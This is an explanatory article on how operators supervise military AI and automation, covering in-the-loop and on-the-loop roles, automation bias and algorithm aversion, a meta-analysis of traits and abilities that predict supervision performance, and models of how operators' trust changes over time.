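# Human-machine teaming in military AI: how operators' personalities and emotions affect supervision

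## What does a person do when supervising a military AI system?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find targets in surveillance footage, rank courses of action, steer uncrewed aircraft and shoot down incoming missiles. In most of these uses a person, the operator, oversees what the machine recommends or does. Operators range from a member of a drone crew to an officer who approves a strike. Engineers have an older name for the work, supervisory control. In the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* it means that the person sets the system's goals, monitors whether things are going normally, works out what is wrong when they are not, and steps in. (A supervised AI system, in this sense, has nothing to do with supervised learning, a way of training models on labelled examples.)

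Operators differ in ability, temperament, mood and motive, and those differences can affect how well the system works. *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020), a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, cites several studies in which the effectiveness of an autonomous system depended on who was operating it. Brady and colleagues also suspect that the military's tests for recruits miss some of the aptitudes these jobs require.

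### Three kinds of supervision

Some operators supervise decision-support systems, which analyse data and make recommendations but leave the decision to a person. In a typical task, software marks a vehicle in an image as a likely missile launcher, and an analyst compares the image with other intelligence before passing the target on or discarding it. The Maven Smart System, a large American example made by Palantir, merges intelligence and sensor data for commanders and speeds up targeting. Pentagon officials quoted by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. They also said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. That is roughly one target every four minutes on average, day and night. Many people shared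 the work, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on a single target.

Other operators supervise several vehicles at once. In December 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *small uncrewed aircraft systems*, an ordinary US crew of one pilot and one sensor operator controlled three MQ-9 Reaper drones. Much of the job is dividing attention among the aircraft and noticing which one needs a decision. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, says that each extra platform adds another feed to watch and another set of decisions to make, and that most cheap drones still have an operator each. Manufacturers are trying to change that ratio. The Israeli firm Aeronautics reports in Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* that one person flew several of its drones from a single ground station. Swarms, whose members react to events collectively,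 are further off. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) mentions live-fire trials but no use on a meaningful scale in Ukraine.

In air defence, the machine may fire before anyone has approved the shot. The US Patriot missile-defence system has an automatic mode, in which the crew's task is to watch and to stop any engagement that should not happen. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes a case from Iraq in April 2003. A Patriot system misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready". Although this was not an order to fire, it had the same effect in automatic mode, and a few seconds later the system launched and killed the pilot.

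### In the loop and on the loop

Specialists define the operator's role by its relation to the machine's cycle of observing, deciding and acting. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes the three usual roles. With a human *in the loop*, the system does nothing until a person approves, which suits decisions far enough apart for the person to weigh each one. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while the person receives status updates and can redirect it, which suits work too fast for case-by-case approval. A human *out of the loop* may give some guidance at the start but then takes no further part, perhaps because the vehicle has lost contact.

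The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which governs such weapons in the United States, classifies weapons rather than operators. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override but which need no further input. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones.

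A Patriot in automatic mode therefore has its crew on the loop, because there may be too little time for them to approve each shot. In the 2012 version of its directive, the Department of Defense allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons for the local defence of crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too sudden or too numerous for slower methods, but did not let these weapons select people as targets.

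The operator's position in or on the loop depends on more than engineering. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that a person makes the final decision to attack or abort, which puts that person in the loop. US policy does not require a human in the loop, although Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that Pentagon officials and world leaders often say it does. The definitions may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* records that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an updated directive within 90 days, but in August the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still carried the 2023 text.

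These labels don't measure how well an operator supervises. An operator in the loop can approve every recommendation after two seconds, and an operator on the loop can be alert enough to stop the only bad shot in a month. The most likely mistake for an operator in the loop is approving a bad recommendation, while for an operator on the loop it is intervening too late or not at all.

### Is supervision teamwork?

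Military writers often call all of this "human-machine teaming", but specialists disagree about whether supervision counts as teaming. Brady and colleagues argue that a person who merely supervises automation, or assigns it tasks, is interacting with it, not teaming with it. In their view, teaming also requires such things as shared goals, shared awareness, a desire for interdependence, and trust. In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, written for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) define the term more broadly, to include any use of AI and autonomous systems alongside human decision-makers, analysts, operators and watchkeepers. They also urge the Pentagon to count software that has no physical form, so an officer consulting a logistics program would qualify.

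In *What, Why and When?*, a study from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) argue that such a broad definition makes the word "teaming" meaningless. In their example, software recognises targets for a drone operator, who passes the locations to artillery. This fits the British defence ministry's description of teaming as an "effective integration" of humans, AI and robotics, yet the software shares no understanding of the situation with the operator, and the two do not trade tasks as circumstances change. The study proposes a continuum from tool to teammate. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing surveillance footage, sits near the tool end. "Loyal wingman" drones, which take tasks from the pilot of a crewed fighter, are further along but still short of a teammate. AI systems have advanced a good deal since these placements were made in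 early 2024, so the placements are likely to become outdated sooner than the scale itself.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman would drop the teammate metaphor. He argues that users who expect a teammate may be misled and disappointed, and that terms such as "supertools" make it clear that the machine serves the person. The National Academies committee replies that armed forces have long worked with animals, that team members need not be equals, and that the criteria for a good teammate give designers a goal, even though the AI systems it examined fell well short of them. The committee is defending a research goal, but for an operator with a recommendation on the screen, Shneiderman's worry about what users will believe is more pressing. Konaev and colleagues report that people tend to expect a lot from intelligent software and then, after it makes an error, rate it lower than it deserves.

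Whether these jobs count as teaming matters less when the question is how operators differ. In all three, people and machines work on one task and depend on each other's actions, which is enough for a team in the broad sense. Brady and colleagues define teams more strictly, but they accept that people supervise and multitask both inside and outside true teams, so experiments on supervision are relevant to both.

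### Trust, reliance and two ways of getting them wrong

Hobbs and Li use a common definition of trust as the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output. An operator with ten seconds to decide may rely on a system they distrust, and one who trusts the system may still double-check its output because they are required to. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, with recordings of brain activity, or by watching whether people take the system's advice. Strictly, the last method measures reliance, so a study can report a finding about trust without asking participants about their attitudes.

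Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches its reliability, and it depends on the setting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target-recognition program is right 95% of the time in open desert and 65% of the time in a city. An operator who splits their work evenly between the two and always expects the program to be right 80% of the time is correct on average, but trusts it too little in the desert and too much in the city.

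Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, takes two forms. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. Konaev and colleagues describe a flight-simulator experiment that tested 25 pilots for both. When a false alarm indicated an engine fire while every other engine reading was normal, all of the pilots shut the engine down. In the omission test, data such as an altitude clearance was loaded incorrectly with no alert, and the pilots often failed to notice. Automation bias occurs partly because people tend to choose whichever option takes the least mental effort, and accepting a machine's answer is usually easier than checking it.

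Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which a person rejects a machine's advice although it is at least as good as the alternative. Rejecting advice from a bad system is good judgement. Konaev and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer human forecasts even though algorithms generally forecast better. Aversion can also follow a single failure. The F-16 fighter has an automatic system, which uses no machine learning, that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots, but one pilot told researchers that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Experiments on how often military personnel err in each direction have produced mixed results.

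### What the operator brings, and what the day brings

A trait is a lasting disposition, such as conscientiousness or a tendency to worry, while a state is a passing condition, such as fear, anger, fatigue or boredom. In Brady and colleagues' account, traits affect states, states affect behaviour, and behaviour affects performance, while the operating environment strengthens or weakens each link. An anxious operator with six video feeds might become stressed, skip a check and approve the wrong target. With only one feed, the same person's anxiety might make no difference. Brady and colleagues therefore want to know why a trait predicts performance, and under what conditions, before anyone uses it to pick operators for systems that do not yet exist.

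Researchers divide trust in automation into three layers. *Dispositional* trust is a person's general readiness to trust machines, and varies with personality, age and culture. Hobbs and Li cite studies in which extroverts trusted automation more and people high in neuroticism trusted it less. *Situational* trust depends on the task, the surroundings and the person's state of mind at the time. For instance, an operator may rely on the machine more under high workload. *Learned* trust comes from experience with automation, including training.

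The evidence on dispositional trust often comes from outside the military. In a global survey of 18,000 adults that Konaev and colleagues discuss, 70% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, against 25% in the United States. The survey asked the general public about AI in general, so it is a poor guide to how a Patriot missile crew will behave. Learned trust can leave people less ready for a rare failure when a system has a long record of reliability. Skilled pilots and air traffic controllers who have worked with highly reliable automation are worse at spotting its faults than they are when working manually.

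The layers also act together. Konaev and colleagues see all three in the 2003 Patriot case: operators junior in age and rank, training that reinforced reliance on the system, and the stress of an expected chemical attack. Their account of the training and stress is well grounded, but age and rank are only proxies for disposition.

### One machine, two operators

The choice of operator can change how many of a system's errors get through. In a hypothetical example, a decision-support system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Operator A catches 80 of the errors, so 20 get through. Operator B, using the same system, catches 40, so 60 get through, three times as many.

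An operator has to accept good recommendations as well as catch errors. Someone who rejected four in five recommendations at random would, on average, catch 80 errors, as many as A, but would also reject 720 of the 900 good recommendations. In this example, A rejects 90 of the good recommendations and B rejects 9.

| Invented example: 1,000 recommendations | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
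| Wrong recommendations caught | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 20 | 60 |
| Good recommendations rejected | 90 | 9 |
| Good recommendations approved | 810 | 891 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| Mistakes of both kinds | 110 | 69 |

A and B are about equally good at telling right advice from wrong, but A is more inclined to reject advice. Signal detection theory, the standard statistical treatment of such judgements, separates that skill from the readiness to say no. It measures the skill by converting the share of errors caught and the share of good advice rejected into standard deviations on a bell curve, then subtracting the second from the first. A scores about 2.12 and B about 2.07. A difference in temperament alone could explain why A rejects more advice.

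The better operator for a commander to choose depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A approves 40 fewer wrong recommendations than B but rejects 81 more good ones, so A is the better choice whenever a wrong approval does more than about twice the harm of a wrong rejection. In strikes near civilians, it presumably does far more than twice the harm. In missile defence, where a wrong rejection can let a warhead through, it may do less than twice the harm, and B would then be the better choice.

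## Which traits and abilities predict how well someone supervises automation?

Researchers who study operators' personalities mostly use the five-factor model, or Big Five, which scores each person on five scales. Conscientious people are careful, organised and self-disciplined. Agreeable people are cooperative and trusting, and extraverts are outgoing and energetic. People high in openness to experience like novelty and complexity, and describe themselves as reflective. People high in neuroticism are prone to anxiety, hostility and insecurity; some researchers reverse this scale and call it emotional stability. Most people score near the middle of each scale, so the model does not sort people into types. A typical questionnaire has 10 or 20 statements per trait, and people rate how well each one describes them.

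Tests of ability usually have right answers. A test of spatial ability may ask whether two drawings could show the same cube from different sides. Working memory is the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, as an operator does when comparing the fuel levels of several drones. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. Attentional control is the ability to focus on one thing and then shift to another at will. Researchers class it as an ability, but they usually measure it by asking people how good they are at it rather than by testing them.

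### Pooling the experiments

Most experiments on these questions are small, and their results often disagree. Brady and colleagues therefore combined them in a meta-analysis. They searched three databases for studies that had measured at least one trait or ability and at least one outcome of interest. The main analysis included only studies in which participants had help from automation. This excluded studies in which people flew a drone by remote control, which is closer to manual control than to supervision.

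Many researchers gave participants a personality questionnaire but did not report how the scores correlated with performance. Brady and colleagues calculated some of the missing correlations from other statistics and obtained others from the original researchers. They then averaged the correlations, giving larger samples more weight and allowing for the true correlation to vary between kinds of study.

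Spatial ability had the strongest correlation with performance, at .52 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship), followed by working memory at .43 and self-reported attentional control at .33. The search found no studies of fluid intelligence in people working with automation, but fluid intelligence did predict performance on two tasks that make up much of a supervisor's job, with correlations of .40 for monitoring and .42 for multitasking.

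Suppose a commander picks two operators at random and predicts that the one with the higher test score will do the job better. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the prediction will be right 67% of the time with a correlation of .52, 64% with .43 and 61% with .33, compared with 50% by chance.

A modest correlation is more useful when selecting many people at once. In an invented example, candidates would catch an average of 60 of every 100 errors the machine makes, with a standard deviation of 10. Taking only the top fifth on spatial ability would raise the average to about 67. That gain is worthwhile for an air force choosing hundreds of operators, though many rejected candidates would have done better than some of those selected.

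Personality traits predicted performance less well. Conscientiousness had a correlation of .26 with performance, neuroticism −.17 and agreeableness .15. The correlation for openness was small and not statistically significant, and extraversion's was close to zero. In the same hypothetical pool, selecting the most conscientious fifth would raise the average number of errors caught from 60 to about 64.

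These estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for conscientiousness runs from .08 to .42, so a commander who picks the more conscientious of two operators might get the better supervisor anywhere from 53% to 64% of the time. For extraversion the interval runs from −.44 to .36, so the trait could be a serious handicap, a real advantage or irrelevant. Brady and colleagues present the personality results as a summary of a young field, which should guide further research.

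They also pooled studies of monitoring and multitasking, which did not have to involve automation:

| Correlation with performance | Working with automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | .43 | .31 | .27 |
| Attentional control | .33 | .28 | .16 |
| Conscientiousness | .26 | .19 | −.07 |
| Neuroticism | −.17 | −.15 | −.16 |

### Why a trait might help or hurt

Conscientiousness illustrates why the working environment matters in the causal chain that Brady and colleagues propose, which runs from traits through states and behaviour to performance. Careful, persevering people should be good at watching a screen on which little happens, and the pooled correlation between conscientiousness and monitoring is positive. The correlation with multitasking is negative and tiny, but every study in the analysis found it in the same direction.

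One explanation is that conscientious people want to do things themselves and to know what information the machine used. This is useful for an analyst checking one possible missile launcher, but less so for an operator with several drones who has to leave most of the work to the software. In an experiment that Brady and colleagues cite, conscientious participants relied less on accurate automation when their workload was high. They were also less accurate and missed more tasks. Yet conscientiousness had a moderate positive correlation with trust in automation, perhaps because a person can trust a machine and still insist on checking its work. Brady and colleagues expect training to reduce the problem.

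Neuroticism has the most consistent results of the five traits, at around −.16 for all three kinds of task. Stress is the most likely reason. Neuroticism was by far the strongest predictor of stress and the only trait associated with more of it. Anxiety takes up working memory, which operators need to follow several things at once. Neuroticism might also lead people to use automation less, because negative emotions tend to have that effect, but its correlation with trust was weaker than many researchers would expect.

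The evidence for this chain is incomplete. Brady and colleagues could estimate how traits relate to stress and trust, but found too few comparable studies to do the same for workload, complacency or situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what may happen next). Even for stress, most of the evidence comes from separate sets of studies, one linking neuroticism to stress and another linking stress to worse performance. An earlier study of multitasking supported the full path from neuroticism through anxiety to poorer results, but nobody has shown the same for a crew supervising weapons.

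Agreeableness probably affects supervision through trust. There is some evidence that people who readily trust other people also trust an automated system more at first. Whether this extra trust helps must depend on how reliable the machine is, so a correlation averaged over many systems is a poor guide to any particular one. Extraverts did slightly worse at monitoring (−.15), which fits the idea that they find long, quiet tasks hard. Researchers have also suggested that extraverts do better when a lot is happening, but studies of multitasking have had mixed results.

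Several narrower characteristics predicted performance about as well as the broad traits, or better. One is coping style, a person's usual way of handling stress. People who cope by working on the problem did better at monitoring (.34), while people who ignore it or put it out of their minds did worse (−.33). Both relationships are stronger than the one for conscientiousness. Brady and colleagues suggest that a third style, focusing on one's own feelings, might lead an operator to blame the machine for a bad result when a change of approach would help.

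Brady and colleagues report a correlation of +.31 between boredom proneness and performance, which would mean that people who bore easily make better supervisors. But they also say that easily bored people struggle to stay attentive through long periods of monitoring, which implies the opposite. The plus sign may be a mistake, or some of the studies may have used a measure on which higher scores mean worse performance, such as reaction time. Until someone settles which it is, the figure is no use for choosing operators.

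Video game experience had a correlation of .30 with how well people supervised automation. A 2018 meta-analysis that Brady and colleagues cite found no evidence that playing video games improves cognitive ability, so the correlation may not mean that games train people to supervise machines. People who already have the relevant abilities may enjoy games more, or gamers may find this kind of work less stressful.

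### Expecting machines to be perfect

Psychologists have also devised a scale to measure beliefs about machines in general, which they call the perfect automation schema. Its two parts are *high expectations*, the belief that automated systems perform flawlessly, and *all-or-none thinking*, the belief that a system that makes one mistake is broken. Someone can hold the first belief without the second, expecting near-perfect performance but forgiving an occasional mistake.

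In two experiments with a robot simulator and a survey of F-16 pilots, people with high expectations of automation trusted it more, whereas all-or-none thinking made no significant difference. The pilots rated the automatic system that pulls their aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. According to Air University's *performance wing team researches human machine trust*, the system can briefly take over when a pilot has passed out under high G-forces. An unconscious pilot cannot supervise the system, so trust in it matters mainly for whether the pilot leaves it switched on.

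Brady and colleagues found the same split when they pooled studies of trust: trust correlated moderately with high expectations, but its correlation with all-or-none thinking was near zero. They also cite an experiment in which all-or-none thinkers trusted the machine more at the start but lost trust faster once it made errors. Averaging trust over the whole session could hide that pattern, because the early trust and later distrust would cancel out. The pooled estimates come from a single group of authors, and some studies used only part of the scale. The weak result for all-or-none thinking may also partly reflect poor questions.

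The scale appeals to commanders because its questions are about machines, unlike those of the Big Five. But the evidence mostly links answers on one questionnaire to answers on another. An operator who says that automated systems are perfect will probably also say that a particular system is trustworthy, but that doesn't show whether the operator will miss more of the system's errors.

### The same trait in different jobs

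Szalma and Taylor (2011) describe *Individual Differences In Response To Automation* as the first study of how all Big Five personality traits relate to people's responses to automation. They asked 161 college students to look for threats on two or four displays from a simulated uncrewed ground vehicle, with help from automation that was either 75% or 95% reliable. Task difficulty had the largest effect on the results. Neuroticism was associated with worse performance only in some conditions, and the relationship between a trait and an outcome generally depended on at least one feature of the task. For extraversion and agreeableness, the link with worry and frustration changed direction between conditions.

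The direction of a trait's effect can change between jobs, as it can within one experiment, and openness is the clearest example. US Air Force researchers gave a Big Five questionnaire to officers training as drone pilots, 170 in initial flight screening and 110 in a later instrument course. Officers higher in openness did worse on several measures of training. Adding openness to the usual aptitude scores slightly improved predictions of grades, but no personality score improved predictions of who would complete the training. According to Brady and colleagues, the researchers' explanation for the worse performance is that the job needs quick decisions and open people are less decisive.

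*There's no "I" in HAT*, a conference paper by Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues, makes the opposite recommendation for a different situation. Developers update software teammates, sometimes without telling users what is new. Rebensky and colleagues argue that openness, adaptability and tolerance of ambiguity help people be patient with these changes and learn from them. They base this on earlier research and did not run an experiment, but the argument is plausible, and developers update current AI systems often. An air force that screened out open-minded candidates because they were slower in drone training might lose the people who would adapt best to the next version of the software.

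Okkonen, Laine and Andersson (2025), in *Interplay of Capability and Personality When Cooperating With Autonomy*, analysed simulated battles from a large Finnish exercise in which squad and platoon leaders used uncrewed ground vehicles to defend a position. The participants were 431 conscripts, 27 officers and 37 reserve officer students. The study measured success by how often the team hit enemy vehicles and soldiers. Scores on a test of reflective thinking, roughly the habit of questioning one's first answer, were the strongest predictor of hits on vehicles. Higher scores also went with more hits on soldiers, as did greater openness. Neuroticism went with more hits on vehicles, the reverse of what the meta-analysis would suggest. Agreeable users were more likely to hit no vehicles, but those who did hit vehicles hit them more often.

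There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Up to five conscripts used the vehicles in each of the 20 groups, so there were at most about 100 users. In half of the battles with vehicles, people operated them openly, and in the other half hidden people played the part of the AI. Hitting targets is also different from supervising well. A leader who sends a vehicle forward at every opportunity might score many hits without noticing that the machine had chosen a bad target. Okkonen and colleagues nevertheless suggest that their findings could help define criteria for assigning people to these roles, and even for excluding some people from them.

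### From questionnaire to behaviour

Another weakness of the trust studies is that people may not behave as their answers suggest. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested this with 17 US Army aviators. In trials of about five minutes, each aviator performed four simulated flying tasks at once and could hand any of them over to automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. The aviators answered a questionnaire before the trials on how readily they trust automation in general, and after each trial they rated their trust in the system they had just used.

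Aviators with a more trusting disposition reported more trust in the system, but neither their disposition nor their reported trust predicted how much they used it. The task mattered much more. In 68 trials, aviators chose to hand over resource management 59 times and system monitoring only 24 times. They were also more likely to accept a prompt to switch the automation on when their workload was high. Every extra 10% of the time with automation on was associated with about one more point on the task score. Aviators used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable.

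Seventeen people are too few to show that disposition has no effect. With that many people, a simple correlation has to reach about .48 to be statistically significant, so the study would probably have missed one as large as the meta-analysis found for conscientiousness. The result is better evidence that disposition isn't the main influence. It also suggests that a commander who wants to know whether someone will over-rely on a machine should watch them use one.

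Neither of these 2025 studies used a language-model assistant. The aviators' automation carried out set tasks at a fixed reliability and gave no arguments for its recommendations. An operator's agreeableness, or the habit of reflective thinking that was such a strong predictor in Finland, might matter more with an assistant that explains its recommendations in fluent prose. This is a guess that correlations from older automation cannot confirm.

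### Should armed forces select operators by personality?

Military experts think personality matters. In *Selection of UAS Personnel (SUPer) Phase I Report*, Williams, Carretta and colleagues (2014) listed 115 skills, abilities and other characteristics from analyses of drone jobs and asked specialists to rate their importance. The specialists judged 78 at least moderately important and thought existing military tests already measured 57 of those. Conscientiousness, stress tolerance, dependability and self-discipline were among the highest rated.

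Defense One's *New mission simulator tests potential drone operators based on personality info* (2017) describes a selection test for potential drone operators that combines simulator performance with personality scores and life history. The test covers trust in automation, disengagement, resilience to stress and an early interest in games or robotics. One of its developers said there was some evidence that this early interest predicts performance.

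These findings may not apply as well to military operators, because many of the participants were students and armed forces choose operators from a much narrower group. US Air Force pilot trainees have an average IQ of about 120, with a standard deviation of 6.6, compared with 15 for adults in general. A test is less useful for choosing between candidates when their scores are similar. If trainees' working memory varied as little as their IQ does, its correlation with performance would fall from .43 to about .21. Working memory would then not clearly predict performance better than conscientiousness does, unless trainees were just as similar in conscientiousness.

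Poor measurement, by contrast, makes correlations look smaller than they are. Many automation experiments use very short personality questionnaires, some with only ten questions for all five traits, and random noise in the scores weakens the observed correlations. If half of the variation in conscientiousness scores were noise, an observed correlation of .26 would imply a true one of about .37. Brady and colleagues think that short questionnaires have almost certainly weakened the published results. But they also point out that many researchers never reported how reliable their questionnaires were, so the size of the effect is unknown.

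Another problem is that small studies that test many traits are likely to find some links by chance. In *Individual Characteristics and Operator Dependence Behaviors in Human-Automation Interaction*, Hidalgo, Schuler and Yang (2024) gave 52 students an imperfect threat detector and measured 28 dimensions of personality, decision style and attitude. They also recorded five behaviours, such as accepting the absence of an alarm without checking for threats. Of the 140 possible pairings, about seven would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone, and the researchers report four. One is that risk-takers were less likely to accept the absence of an alarm without checking. This link may be real or due to chance, and the researchers call the study exploratory and advise caution.

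In one Air Force analysis of drone pilot trainees, adding personality scales to measures of cognitive ability and flying experience raised the share of trainees classified correctly from 57% to 75%. Some of that improvement was probably luck, because the analysis used many scales and few trainees. Testing the same measures on a new group of trainees would show how much of the improvement holds up.

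Faking on personality tests becomes a problem only when the scores count. A student volunteer gains nothing by claiming to be calm and organised, but a recruit who wants to fly drones can easily guess which answers the air force would like. In a comparison of air traffic controllers, job applicants gave more flattering answers than people who took the test only for research. The US Army's personality test is designed to prevent this by making people choose between statements that sound equally good. This should help, but a correlation found among honest volunteers may still not hold among applicants.

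High scores are harder to fake on ability tests than on personality tests, and ability scores correlate more strongly with performance. This evidence gives armed forces good reason to test spatial ability and working memory, but little reason to reject anyone because of a Big Five score. Personality scores might still be useful for placement. For instance, armed forces could assign the most conscientious candidates to check items carefully one at a time rather than supervise many drones. That idea is based on a correlation of −.07 between conscientiousness and multitasking, so it needs a trial before anyone adopts it.

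Other kinds of test may do better than either. Brady and colleagues suggest giving candidates standard monitoring and multitasking tests because these resemble the work, although little research has compared the scores with performance alongside automation. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, may also deserve a larger role. SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from the professional society for workplace psychologists, describes a 2022 reanalysis of hiring research which found that these interviews may predict job performance better than cognitive ability does. The reanalysis covered jobs in general, so its finding may not apply to supervising machines.

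Any check of whether a trait or ability predicts good supervision should count missed errors separately from correct advice that the operator rejected, because a single performance score cannot distinguish skill at spotting errors from a readiness to reject advice.

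## Why do some people's trust follow the machine's record and others' not?

A personality questionnaire describes an operator before the work starts, but the operator's trust changes during the work as they see the machine succeed and fail. Many researchers have measured trust only once, at the end of an experiment, so they missed these changes. Others now ask people to rate it after every trial.

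In these ratings, trust after one trial stays close to trust after the previous trial, failures lower trust more than successes raise it, and the changes shrink with experience. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) found all three patterns among 50 licensed pharmacists who checked prescriptions with an image-recognition system. On a scale from 0 to 100, a correct answer from the system changed trust by an average of 3.0 points and a wrong answer by 15.8.

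Part of this difference, which psychologists call negativity bias, may be sound reasoning. The system was right about 79% of the time. If a pharmacist kept a running average of its results, then at 79% each error would move the average nearly four times as far as each correct answer, because errors were rarer. The pharmacists reacted just over five times as strongly to errors as to correct answers, so the true bias may be smaller than it looks.

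### A formula for trust

Guo and Yang turned these regularities into a formula in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020). Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, then used it to study how people differ:

expected trust = (a0 + ns × ws) / (a0 + ns × ws + b0 + nf × wf)

The formula is a tally of good and bad experiences, and expected trust is the good share of the total.

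- a0 and b0 are the good and bad experiences of automation in general that a person brings to the task.
- ns and nf are the numbers of times this machine has succeeded and failed so far.
- ws and wf are the amounts that each success adds to the good side and each failure adds to the bad side.

Trust therefore always lies between 0 and 1. Researchers call this the Beta model because it assumes a person's ratings scatter around the expected value in a beta distribution, a curve confined to that range. A computer estimates each person's own a0, b0, ws and wf from their ratings. If a0 and b0 are large compared with ws and wf, trust changes slowly, because each result adds little to a large total. The total also grows with every trial, so later results matter less than early ones.

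### Three patterns of trust

Chung and Yang asked 130 people, with an average age of 22.6, to work with a simulated swarm of drones at 100 sites. At each site they had ten seconds to keep a drifting circle on a target with a joystick and to report whether any of four drone photographs showed a person, who counted as a threat. An automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at the start. Participants could see only one task at a time and lost half a second whenever they switched, so checking the photographs lost them points on the joystick task. After each site they learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it on a slider. The researchers randomly gave each person a detector with one of five levels of reliability, from 62% to 70%.

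An algorithm then sorted the participants into three groups by their average trust and how far their ratings strayed from the formula's predictions. Chung and Yang call the 91 people in the largest group "Bayesian decision makers", after the mathematical rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. Their trust was fairly high and close to the predictions. Another 25 people were "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low, and 14 were "oscillators", whose trust swung widely.

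| Group averages | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Expected trust at the start | .64 | .18 | .52 |
| Expected trust after 70 successes and 30 failures | .68 | .16 | .54 |
| Typical gap between rating and prediction | .06 | .06 | .24 |
| Trials in which they followed the detector blindly | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Joystick score (out of 1,000) | 695 | 562 | 712 |
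| Detection score (out of 500) | 387 | 402 | 375 |

The expected values in the table come from putting each group's average parameters into the formula. For the Bayesian decision makers, a0 is 231.93, b0 is 128.35, ws is 2.21 and wf is 1.88, so their trust starts at 231.93 / 360.28, or .64. Over 100 trials, the detector is right 70 times and wrong 30 times. The good side grows by 70 × 2.21 to 386.63 and the bad side by 30 × 1.88 to 184.75, which raises trust to .68. For the disbelievers, the corresponding parameters are 71.78, 335.22, 0.43 and 6.48, and their trust falls from .18 to .16 despite the same record.

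Disbelievers start with low trust and seem to lack the high initial expectations that, according to Hobbs and Li, people usually have of automation. They also weigh the evidence differently. At these values, one failure counts as much as 15 successes, so a detector would need to be right about 94% of the time for their trust to settle at .5.

These averages only illustrate how the groups differ, because no individual necessarily had these exact values. They fail even as an illustration for the oscillators, because the formula predicts almost constant trust for that group. The oscillators' actual ratings were typically about a quarter of the scale away from the prediction, so the formula cannot explain why their trust swings.

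### Does only one group learn from the record?

The formula predicted disbelievers' trust almost as well as it predicted Bayesian decision makers' trust, although the name "Bayesian decision maker" suggests that the other groups ignored the evidence. The two groups differed mainly in how much they trusted the detector. A person can follow the formula closely while giving successes very little weight.

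A close fit does not prove that someone was learning, either. A participant who set the slider at .6 in the first trial and never moved it would match the formula almost perfectly and count as a Bayesian decision maker.

Unchanging ratings may be common. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported how accurate they expected it to be in future. In 67% of trials, their answer did not change. On average, reported beliefs moved about half as far as a Bayesian benchmark, but in the trials where they changed, they moved almost as far as the benchmark. A gradual average change can therefore come from people who usually keep the same answer and occasionally change it a lot. Participants were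 more likely to change their answer when a result was further from what they expected. Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged answer may hide a small change of mind or come from rounding or fatigue.

Sometimes a whole group's trust ratings fail to follow the machine's record. In the experiment described in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, the automation became more reliable during the session for one group and less reliable for another, but both groups reported about the same trust.

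In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) found the same three types with a robot that was right 85% of the time. Chung and Yang later found them at every level of reliability they tested. But Yang co-wrote all of these studies, including the one that introduced the formula.

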